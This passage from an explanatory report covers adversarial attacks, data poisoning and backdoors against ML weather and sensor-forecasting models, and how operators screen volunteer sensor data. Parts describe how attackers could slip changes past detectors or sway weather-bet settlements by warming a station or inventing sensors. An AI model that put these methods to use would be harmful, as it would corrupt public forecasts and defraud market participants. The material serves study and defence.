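Tests on other models also suggest that a model that copes well with broken sensors may cope badly with a deliberate attack. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) found that the forecast mostly kept its large-scale weather patterns under random noise, although the model might misstate the strength and duration of extreme events. In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), crafted changes reduced a detector's performance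 considerably, while random noise reduced it only slightly. The crafted changes were also somewhat larger than the noise, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

### Why a statistical test missed the changes

All weather observations contain some error, so an attacker's changes only have to look like ordinary error. Imgrund and colleagues checked for them with a chi-square test for variance, which asks whether the errors in a set of values are more spread out than they should be. It calculates

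$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of values, $s^2$ the variance of their errors and $\sigma^2$ the variance expected in clean data. If the errors follow a bell curve, statisticians know how large the result should be for clean data, and the test raises an alarm when it is larger. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, the detection rates in three sets of attacks were only 3.07, 2.96 and 0.20 per cent.

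A small calculation shows why such changes are hard to detect. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the attack adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.04. Variances add, so the total variance rises by 0.16 per cent. A global map with one point per degree has 65,160 points. Even if the errors at all these points were independent, the measured variance would differ between clean maps by about 0.55 per cent, enough to hide the increase. A test that flags 5 per cent of clean maps would flag about 9 per cent of altered ones. Detection is harder in practice, because nobody knows the expected variance exactly and errors at neighbouring points are correlated.

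However, a variance test ignores how the changes are arranged, and they work because of their arrangement. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), a study of false tropical cyclone tracks, trained a detector on examples of its own attack. Detection rose from 30 to 80 per cent at one alarm threshold and from 10 to 70 per cent at a stricter one, with no false alarms. But there were only ten cases, and if each supplied one clean input, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26 per cent. The test also used the same type of attack as the training, so the detector may do worse against other types.

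### From a global grid to a garden thermometer

The attacker in the GenCast experiment knew the whole model. This is plausible for a model that outside researchers can run themselves, but a weather service could keep its own version private. More importantly, Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished global grid, with satellite data in mind, rather than the raw readings of individual stations.

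Weather services produce such a grid by data assimilation, which combines many kinds of observation with an earlier forecast. Suppose public stations supply 20 per cent of the weight for the temperature in one grid cell. If an attacker controls a tenth of those stations and raises each reading by 2 degrees, the cell's temperature rises by

$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.04 \text{ degrees}.$$

A reading that is wrong by two degrees would pass many neighbour checks, and the attack makes such small changes that 0.04 degrees may be enough for one cell. But it needs the right change in a great many cells, including some over the ocean, and in variables that garden stations do not measure. When Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera repeated the attack in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), its changes to temperature and wind were largest at high altitudes, and no number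 of false thermometers would give someone control over the wind ten kilometres up.

The percentages from GenCast therefore cannot be converted into a number of stations. Models that take station readings directly, such as ObsCast, skip part of the blending that protects a global grid, so they might be easier to influence locally. None of these experiments attacked such a model. A useful test would change the readings of only a few real stations, by amounts that pass the usual quality checks, and measure how far the local forecast moved.

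### Later attacks and a re-test

Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, another learned weather model, in *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025). Their attacker also knew the whole model. They made its 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours, even when they changed only the temperature near the ground. When they altered only a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match their target. They suggest that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between places, which, if true, would give some protection against an attacker with stations in only one region. They demonstrated the attack on one starting state and gave no success rate.

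The paper also describes the changes as smaller than random noise. By its measure, the patch attack was 0.105 times the size of the noise and the worldwide temperature attack 0.565 times. These ratios can mislead because the noise covered all 20 weather quantities everywhere, whereas each attack changed only one quantity, and the patch covered about 6 per cent of the map. Per altered value, the patch attack was about twice as strong as the noise and the worldwide attack about 2.5 times as strong. A check on the temperature field alone would therefore have a better chance of detecting the attacks than the published ratios suggest.

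*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) had already produced local false forecasts from inputs that stayed close to the originals. The cyclone study found that such attacks became harder the further the false track was from the real one.

Ueyama and colleagues re-tested the GenCast attack as a comparison in their study of whether small interventions in the atmosphere could reduce dangerous rainfall. They used all 219 extreme rainfall events worldwide in 2022 that met their criterion, and allowed changes only to temperature and wind in one of the two input maps. The attack cut the forecast rain in the target area by 95 per cent.

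The result looked wrong in several ways. In some cases the rain vanished without affecting neighbouring areas, when it should have fallen somewhere else. GenCast's internal calculations also differed visibly from those for real weather. When the researchers gave the same changes to GraphCast, which has a different design, the rain decreased in the examples from India and Brazil, but not by enough in the one from Japan.

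Forecasters might use these signs to detect an attack, for example by comparing two models or watching a model's internal state. Ueyama and colleagues did not test this, and their method suggests that an attacker could adapt. The method steers the model towards less rain while keeping the forecast closer to realistic weather. At one setting it removed 80 per cent of the rain in the target area and disturbed the forecast elsewhere about a fifth as much as the original attack.

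### The case for waiting, and the case against

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the deployment of such models until they are better protected. This seems reasonable, because people order evacuations and set electricity prices based on forecasts, weather services depend on data from many suppliers, and the test the researchers tried hardly ever detected the changes.

But waiting also has a downside, since the authors describe these models as more accurate and faster than traditional methods, including for extreme events. A forecast that misses a real storm because the service kept an older model does harm. The loss from waiting is certain, whereas nobody is known to have carried out the attack, which requires control of the data feeding a global forecast.

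Somebody with that control could probably mislead a traditional model as well, because small differences in the starting conditions grow in any realistic simulation of the atmosphere. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) describes a way to find the fastest-growing differences in both physical and learned models. The method is meant to show forecasters how uncertain a forecast is. The search does take much less computing with learned models, because they run so quickly.

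Nobody has yet settled whether the changes that distort GenCast's forecasts would also distort a physical model's, and Ueyama and colleagues leave this test for future work. They note that changes which do not fit the physics may fade quickly in a physical model, so a large disagreement between the two forecasts could be a sign of tampering. A service that runs both models side by side would get most of the benefit of the learned model without relying on it alone. The argument for delaying adoption is much stronger where a learned model would replace the physical one and trigger warnings automatically.

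### Poisoned archives

Data poisoning can make a model worse. Several studies test this in federated learning, in which each contributor trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server never receives the readings, so it cannot run quality control on them. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data raised the shared model's forecasting errors by 131 per cent in the worst case.

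A backdoor makes a model produce a forecast that the attacker chose when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the recent readings. The model otherwise forecasts normally, so a backdoor is harder to notice than a sudden doubling of the model's error. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, tested four published backdoor attacks on archives of traffic, weather and electricity use.

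The attacks altered about 30 per cent of the series in each archive, a series being the record of one sensor or one quantity. In the two main attacks, the false episodes began at 3 per cent of the time steps. Each training example contained 12 past values and the 12 that followed, and the examples overlapped, so each altered value appeared in 24 examples. If the episodes were evenly spaced, at least 72 per cent of the examples for an affected series would contain at least one false value.

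The table shows results for one of the attacks, DEBA-MTS. The "effect" is the share of forecasts that are closer to the attacker's target than to the truth when the trigger is present, minus the share when it is absent. The last two columns concern SafeTime, the defence that Obioma and colleagues propose.

| Archive | Series altered | Effect, no defence | Effect with SafeTime | Honest series wrongly flagged |
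|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 107 of 358 | 0.795 | −0.001 | 0 of 251 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 92 of 307 | 0.600 | 0.030 | 1 of 215 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 51 of 170 | 0.779 | 0.001 | 4 of 119 |
| Weather | 6 of 21 | 0.989 | 0.002 | 9 of 15 |
| Electricity | 96 of 321 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 12 of 225 |

SafeTime looks for the lesson that the attacker has to teach. A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average of what followed each situation in the archive. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the attacker changed the values that followed a trigger. Then

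$$\text{forecast after the trigger} - \text{natural forecast} = E[\Delta \mid \text{trigger}].$$

The attacker must repeat some common change after similar histories, because the model would learn nothing from false changes that averaged zero. Each repetition also gives the defender more evidence. SafeTime checks whether a sudden movement recurs more often than movements at the same time on other days. It then replaces the suspicious series' training targets with estimates from the other series. It keeps the original readings in the inputs, so the model trains on the trigger followed by ordinary behaviour.

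This worked even when the attacker knew the defence and could test false data against it in advance. Those attacks had an effect of 0.73 to 0.95 before the defence and at most 0.015 after it. Ordinary forecasting error also fell in most tests, because the replacement removed damage from the poisoning.

SafeTime performed less well on the weather archive, where it wrongly flagged 9 of the 15 honest series. Four of the 21 series were hard to predict from the others. The only station in a valley would also be hard to predict from other stations, and replacing its record with an estimate from them would erase the local information that made it useful. The method also assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the series, which a Sybil attack could violate.

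Comparable experiments on archives of volunteers' air-quality readings are hard to find. The traffic results may also apply to dense city networks, where readings from neighbouring sensors rise and fall together, but smoke from a single chimney is much less predictable than rush-hour traffic.

### Poisoning the clean period

An attacker can also corrupt the data from which a detector learns what is normal. In the earlier calibration example, a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent put the threshold at the 990th smallest score from 999 clean hours. If an attacker gives ten of those hours very high scores, the 990th smallest score is one of those ten, so the attacker can set the threshold at any level.

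Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues calibrated the Melbourne detector on half a year of data, or 4,416 hours. Corrupting 44 of those hours, less than two days' worth, would be enough to inflate a fixed threshold. A stricter false-alarm target makes this easier. At 0.1 per cent, one corrupted hour out of 999 would be enough. The adaptive version would lower an inflated threshold once alarms became too rare, but attacks could go undetected until then. An operator could check the highest-scoring hours by hand before accepting the threshold, since those hours determine it.

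Several experiments show that detectors can learn the wrong patterns from false data. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes attacks on smart-meter readings and on the stored differences that define a detector's safe margin, both of which harmed the detector. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Du and colleagues, who corrupted archived records of electricity demand before the detector was trained, while keeping the false records physically plausible.

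Physical manipulation can have the same effect. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a device that learned the normal vibrations of factory machinery. The researchers played certain sounds at its vibration sensors during training, and the device later accepted abnormal vibrations as normal.

A detector that keeps learning from new data can still be corrupted by false readings after its first training. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested this with artificial signals and data from a water-treatment system. A sequence of intermediate false signals shifted the detector's predictions until the final attack differed from them by less than the alarm threshold. Comparing the current detector's alarms with those of an old, unchanged copy would reveal such a drift, but would also flag real changes such as a new season.

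### Limiting the pull of outliers

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. With squared error, a reading that is ten times as far off has a hundred times the loss, so a few wild values can dominate. The Smooth L1 or Huber loss limits this. For an error $e$ and a chosen limit $\delta$, it is

$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

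Once an error exceeds the Huber loss's threshold $\delta$, making it larger does not increase its influence on the model. Suppose nine thermometers report 12 °C, one reports 22 °C, and a model must learn a single value. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, 13 °C, while minimizing the Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ gives 12.11 °C.

Limiting the influence of an outlying reading does little harm if the reading is false, but a great deal if it is the only one from inside a smoke plume. It can also make less efficient use of genuine readings. The median, the extreme version of this approach, needs about 57 per cent more readings than the mean for the same precision when errors follow a bell curve.

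Training with the Smooth L1 loss, which limits the influence of outliers, does not stop a backdoor. The models that Obioma and colleagues poisoned were trained with it, and the attacks still succeeded. False values are rare in the archive as a whole, but they are the majority among the moments that follow a trigger, so the loss treats the true values there as the outliers.

### Trimming

Trimming removes suspicious points during training. The program fits a model, discards the points with the largest errors, refits the model to the rest, and repeats until the set of remaining points stops changing. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) is an early study of poisoning and countermeasures in regression, which predicts numbers.

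In federated learning, the server can trim the contributors' updates instead of the readings. If nine contributors propose a value of 1 for a model parameter and one proposes 5, the mean is 1.4, but dropping the highest and lowest values brings it to 1. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting* (Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni, 2025) examines this defence against poisoned contributors. The defence is awkward to use with weather data, because an honest contributor in the mountains may differ from the rest for good reasons and have its updates dropped every time.

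Trimming depends on false data being hard to fit. Obioma and colleagues report earlier work in which poisoned examples reached the same training loss as clean ones within a few passes through the data. After that, a filter based on loss cannot tell them apart. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) presents attacks designed to balance damage against the risk of detection, and these got past existing defences. In some cases the defended model was less accurate than an undefended one. The paper's own defence, BayesClean, uses the model's uncertainty to decide which training points to reject, and it reduced the damage.

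A physical rule can constrain the model without removing any data. In the Melbourne study, making the model respect the conservation of pedestrian flow raised its average error by 1.5 per cent, from 54.1 to 54.9 people per hour. This increase is small relative to the protection, but the rule had to be part of both training and detection. With five compromised counters, the attack margin fell from 0.39 to 0.21 or less when the researchers used the rule only in training or only in detection. Giving the rule a hundred times as much weight made the forecasts much worse.

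### Training with and without each source

The most direct way to find out what a source does to a model is to train the model again without it. Let $E$ be the error of the full model on trusted data, and $E_{-s}$ the error after leaving out source $s$. If

$$E_{-s} - E < 0,$$

the model is better off without that source. The German temperature study made this comparison for volunteer stations as a group when it found that adding them unscreened made predictions worse.

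Retraining a model without each sensor in turn takes a long time. One training run of the Melbourne model took 3.8 hours on an ordinary graphics card, so doing this for all 58 counters would take about 220 hours, or nine days. Repeated runs of the same model also differed by about 0.5 people per hour in their average error, which may well be more than the effect of leaving out one counter. Training five times for each counter to average out this variation would take about six and a half weeks.

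The comparison can also miss the attacks that matter most. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so removing its source seems to make no difference. And if nine stations send the same false data, leaving out one changes little because the other eight remain. Leaving out whole groups, sorted by owner, registration date or type of hardware, is a better test for collusion and takes much less computing time. Testing six groups of Melbourne counters would take less than a day.

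## How data are screened before use in practice

A retraining test detects a bad source only after it has affected the model, so most operators and modellers try to catch bad readings earlier. Their published rules range from a code attached to every reading to a one-line warning.

### What operators publish

PurpleAir gives every sensor on its air-quality map a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent. The score measures how closely a sensor's two particle counters agree, as staff explained in *Meaning of channel_state*. Sensors with only one counter get a score of 30 by default, according to PurpleAir's *The Confidence Score*. A modeller who kept only sensors scoring above 80 per cent would therefore exclude every single-counter sensor, however good its readings, but would keep a two-counter sensor whose owner had fabricated matching readings.

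If readings from one of a PurpleAir sensor's counters look wrong, software or staff can downgrade that counter. According to PurpleAir's *What does downgraded mean on the graph?*, the sensor's average then excludes that counter, and an owner who disagrees can write to the company. The counter's own readings remain available. In the thread *How to reset downgraded sensor channel?*, the user afx114 had replaced a broken pair of counters, but the map still showed the old warning. Staff had downgraded the counter by hand, so only staff could reverse it, which they did when asked. Other owners in the thread had to ask whether a person or a program had downgraded their sensors.

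Downgrading can also be slow. In a 2019 test described on Public Lab, a community science website, a volunteer taped over one counter's vent, and the downgrade came about a day later. That delay is too long for the same evening's forecast, though PurpleAir may have changed its rules since.

Shippensburg University in Pennsylvania and the Sensor.Community network leave more of the screening to users. Shippensburg republishes PurpleAir readings as files of ten-minute values. Its *Air Quality Read Me File* states that "No quality controls were performed" and warns of gaps, unreasonably high values and zeros that may or may not be correct. The files include readings from both counters, so users can compare them, but a program that treats every zero as clean air may be using false readings. Users who want quality labels for Sensor.Community's open archive have to get them from NILU, which runs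 the FILTER tests, or run similar tests themselves.

The contributor guides for Sensor.Community and openSenseMap mainly cover how to send readings. Rules for suspending a suspect station, notifying its owner and handling appeals are harder to find for these networks than for PurpleAir, which has paid staff to apply them.

Some systems explain each flag. Clarity, a maker of air sensors, marks a failed measurement with a red diamond, which users can click to see why it failed. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, keeps an unusually full record for its city temperature indexes, each of which combines several stations. According to Kalshi's *Get Weather Index*, users can see each station's raw temperature beside a code. The code shows whether the exchange accepted the reading, received it late, never received it or rejected it, and which test a rejected reading failed.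 If too few stations qualify, the exchange publishes no value for that minute.

Official guidance is mostly about faults. OPENAIR's *Data interpretation*, a guide for Australian local governments, recommends testing each new device for at least a week and leaving the test data out of the analysis. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, advises planning for failed sensors and vandalized sites, and deciding in advance how to keep records.

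### What to do with a suspect reading

Suppose a sensor has reported about 12 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre all afternoon and then jumps to 85, while its neighbours stay where they were. A careful operator could handle the reading in six steps:

1. Keep the raw value. OPENAIR advises never deleting original data and storing any corrected values beside it.
2. Attach a flag that names the failed test and the version of the program that ran it. "Failed neighbour check" is more useful than "bad", because the reading might be smoke.
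3. Lower the reading's weight or quarantine it, which means storing it but keeping it out of forecasts and training sets. If a device shows an abnormal trend, OPENAIR's advice is to discount all its data until someone has confirmed the trend or fixed the problem.
4. Look for independent evidence. Someone could take a high-quality portable instrument to the site. For a dust sensor beside a railway, OPENAIR suggests comparing the peaks with the train timetable.
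5. Record the decision, the evidence for it, the date and the person who made it.
6. Restore the reading if the evidence supports it, and mark the old flag as resolved instead of erasing it. If the device was faulty, start a new test period after the repair and leave out the data from the whole period of the fault.

A reference station is not always suitable for the fourth step. OPENAIR recommends comparing its readings with an average from many sensors in roughly similar places, taken over four hours or more. A low reading at a station in a park does not show that a short peak recorded beside a busy road is false.

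Flagging is usually safer than deletion because the operator can reverse it. If a filter removes readings of real smoke, someone can run a better filter later only if the raw values still exist. Deletion also destroys evidence of an attack. When GQ Electronics removed the false radiation readings around New York, outsiders lost most of what they could have studied. The company could have hidden the readings from the map and kept them in a closed archive.

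However, flagging helps only if users check the flags. PurpleAir's *API Fields Descriptions* lists both averages that exclude downgraded counters and separate fields for each counter, so a user who picks the separate fields has to check for downgrades. It would be safer to leave flagged readings out of the standard download and offer the full record as an option. Deletion is still sometimes right, for example when a volunteer withdraws permission to publish readings that reveal a home address.

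### Safeguards for training data

Operators often correct their archives, so two groups that train on "the 2026 data" may have different data. They can avoid this by using the same fixed, dated copy. Whoever makes the copy can also publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone can check later whether the file has changed. The fingerprint doesn't show that the readings were true when they were copied.

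A provenance record should list the device, its declared location, its software, and every correction and flag. Kalshi's *Get Weather Index Calibrations* describes a good partial example. The exchange publishes each station's weight and its offset, meaning how much warmer or cooler the station normally runs than its peers. It re-estimates the offsets weekly and keeps every version on record, so anyone can recalculate past values. The weekly update never changes the weights, so nobody can raise a station's weight by reporting accurately and then exploit it, as they could with a trust score.

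Waiting before using a new sensor's data gives the operator time to find faults and prevents quick attacks with newly invented stations. OPENAIR's one-week delay is long enough to spot many broken devices. A month would be better for finding thermometers placed indoors, because the CrowdQC+ test for them needs about that much data. Neither delay would stop an attacker willing to wait.

A cap limits how much one contributor can influence training. If the other contributors' weights add up to $R$ and nobody may have more than a share $c$ of the total, a contributor's combined weight $s$ must satisfy

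$$s \le \frac{c}{1-c}\,R.$$

The cap should apply to owners, not devices, because someone could get around a per-device cap by buying more sensors. A person with several accounts can still evade it. The cap also does little for a street with only one sensor, which supplies nearly all the local information even if its share of the whole archive is tiny.

The group also needs trusted data that it never uses for training, to test whether a new model has become worse. If it later finds poisoned readings, it should remove them from the fixed copy and train again from the start, because training the old model further on good data might leave some of the damage in place. Retraining from the start takes little computation for a model the size of the Melbourne one, but may take a lot for a large weather model.

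### An example with 200 sensors

Suppose a university group collects PM2.5 readings from 200 volunteer sensors and 3 reference stations in one city. At 6 p.m. it sorts the sensors for tonight's forecast:

| Result | Sensors | Tonight's forecast | Next year's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 165 | Normal weight | Included, subject to the yearly review |
| No recent reading | 12 | Left out | Gap recorded as missing, not as zero |
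| Registered under 30 days ago | 6 | Left out | Only readings after day 30 |
| Stuck, or counters disagree | 9 | Left out | Left out until repaired and tested again |
| One sensor disagrees with its neighbours | 3 | Quarantined | Depends on an independent check |
| Five sensors together disagree with the rest | 5 | Reduced weight | Depends on an independent check |

The five sensors in the last row are in one riverside district and all report about 80 micrograms, while the group's air-quality model predicts 12. The nearest reference station, four kilometres away, reads 13, which neither confirms nor rules out local smoke. The high readings could come from a fire or from one person running all five accounts.

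The group uses the weighting rule for combining a sensor with a model, $w = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2)$. It normally assumes that the model and a sensor have equal error variances, so a single reading of 80 would raise the map from 12 to 46. For an unconfirmed reading it multiplies the sensor's variance by nine. The weight falls to 0.1, and the map shows

$$12 + 0.1 \times (80 - 12) = 18.8.$$

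If the program treated the five as independent sensors in the same cell, their combined weight would be 5/14 and the map would show about 36. The group therefore counts them as one sensor until it knows who owns them.

A value of 18.8 is too low if there is a fire and too high if the high readings are a hoax. Using it limits the error in the forecast, but it is no basis for deciding whether to warn residents. The group marks the district as having unconfirmed high readings, and someone phones the fire service.

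If the fire service confirms a warehouse fire, the group clears the flags, restores the normal weights and keeps the readings for training. These readings may be especially useful because the model has few other examples of such smoke. If the group finds that one person owns all five sensors and sent the same invented numbers from each, it excludes all data from those accounts.

In January the group reviews the whole year's data. It leaves out readings with unresolved flags and sensors that delivered less than 75 per cent of their expected data, a threshold OPENAIR gives as an example. OPENAIR also warns that a small gap can coincide with a pollution peak, so the group checks when the gaps occurred.

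Suppose 180 sensors remain and one school owns 24 of them, or 13 per cent. If each owner is limited to 5 per cent of the total weight, the school's sensors can have a combined weight of at most $0.05 \times 156 / 0.95 \approx 8.2$, so each gets a weight of 0.34 instead of 1. This loses some information if the school is honest, but the group can raise the limit after visiting the sensors.

With only three reference stations, the group has too few to set one aside permanently for testing. It trains the model three times, each time leaving a different station out of training and calibration and testing the model on it. It then trains the final model with all three stations and saves a dated copy of the data. If a volunteer admits in June that a sensor was in a garage the previous autumn, the group can make a second version of the data without those readings and retrain the model. It keeps the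 first version to explain forecasts it has already issued.

The group can wait for evidence before adding a reading to the training set, which it can't do for tonight's forecast, so it has little reason to include one that it still doubts in January.

### Kalshi's change of source

Screening rules matter more when a reading determines who gets paid. On 27 August 2026, the exchange Kalshi and The Weather Company, the business behind weather.com, announced that Kalshi would settle some weather bets using the company's data. According to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026), trading in Kalshi's weather and climate contracts was on course for $1.1 billion a year. The Weather Company compares readings with those from nearby stations and with a weather model to remove physically implausible values. It promises a documented method for every value, whether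 the value comes from one official station or several sources, but Kalshi still resolves the bets.

Published accounts differ on which Kalshi markets have changed their data source. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, found a notice that New York's daily-high market would switch from the National Weather Service, the US government forecaster, on 14 August. But Kalshi's help page, *Weather Markets*, still lists the National Weather Service as the source for daily temperatures and The Weather Company only for hourly ones. Kalshi's technical documentation describes hourly markets as using the exchange's own multi-station index. Traders therefore have to check each market's rules.

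The new screening should help against a crude attack like the one suspected at the Paris airport, because a neighbour check is designed to find a jump at a single station. But a much smaller change can decide a bet. If the true temperature is 29.8 °C and a contract pays out above 30 °C, the attacker needs to add only 0.3 degrees. The neighbour check in the earlier example allowed a margin of about four degrees, so it could miss this change.

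Bets that switch to another publisher's data may still depend on the same thermometer. The hourly bets settle on The Weather Company's value for the coordinates of a named station, such as O'Hare airport in Chicago. Brown (2026), in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, explains that the hourly temperatures on Weather Underground, which The Weather Company owns, come from airport station reports. If the settlement value also comes from those reports, someone could still influence it by warming the airport's instrument.

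Using several stations weakens that attack. If five stations have equal weights, heating one by 10 degrees raises the average by only 2. But the other stations can then also be a source of false data. The Weather Company's system takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations, according to Claims Journal. If these readings affect the comparison, an attacker could invent stations to support a false rise or to get a true reading rejected. A rejection can also affect payouts, because under one set of Kalshi contract terms, if no data are available, the exchange settles at the last fair price, which it alone determines.

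There is also less time to investigate. Hourly bets settle about 25 to 35 minutes after the market closes, and daily bets on the government's report settle the next morning. Payouts are usually final, even though an archive can be corrected years later. For example, the rules for an older Chicago contract, Kalshi's *CHIHIGH*, exclude any revision made after the contract expires.

Some of the risk then comes from people inside the company, who could learn a value early or alter it. The terms in Robinhood's *Rain in Miami in Sep 2026*, for a bet settled on The Weather Company's data, bar the source's employees from trading. Gil also reports that the company may earn a fee when readers open Kalshi accounts through its links. This gives the company that supplies the result a commercial interest in the betting, though it is not evidence of misconduct.

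Kalshi has since moved towards smaller areas. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes documentation for a feature that lets users request bets on the weather at a place and time of their choice. The areas can be as small as a square kilometre, according to *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (CDC Gaming, 2026). Someone planning to cheat could choose a place with few stations, or one with a station they can reach. Professional traders must offer a price before such a bet can go ahead, and they may refuse an odd request.

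The agreement therefore probably reduces the risk from a large, brief jump at one thermometer. It protects less against small changes, and it moves part of the risk to the company's methods, its staff and any volunteer stations its checks rely on.

### What the 2025 workshop found missing

No operator described here has published a method for distinguishing a deliberate attack from an ordinary fault. In their 2026 report on the workshop, Fortson and colleagues list making this distinction among the open research problems for citizen science, along with developing training methods that can withstand falsified data. They also want researchers to work out who is likely to attack such projects, from hobbyists causing trouble to governments, and why. For cheap sensors, they call for technical standards, tampering alerts and checks that compare one sensor with another.

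Neighbour checks already provide some screening for weather and air quality data. Provenance tracking is less developed. The workshop recommends funding lightweight records that follow volunteers' contributions, changes to models and the computing in between, while protecting privacy. Keeping a calibration record for a few professional stations, as Kalshi does, is much easier than tracking thousands of home-built devices whose owners may not want their addresses known.

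The report also recommends permanent public funding for the platforms. Such funding may matter as much as any new detector, because somebody has to phone the sensor's owner, visit the sensor and remove the flag. PurpleAir can assign these jobs to employees, but a volunteer network may have nobody to do them.
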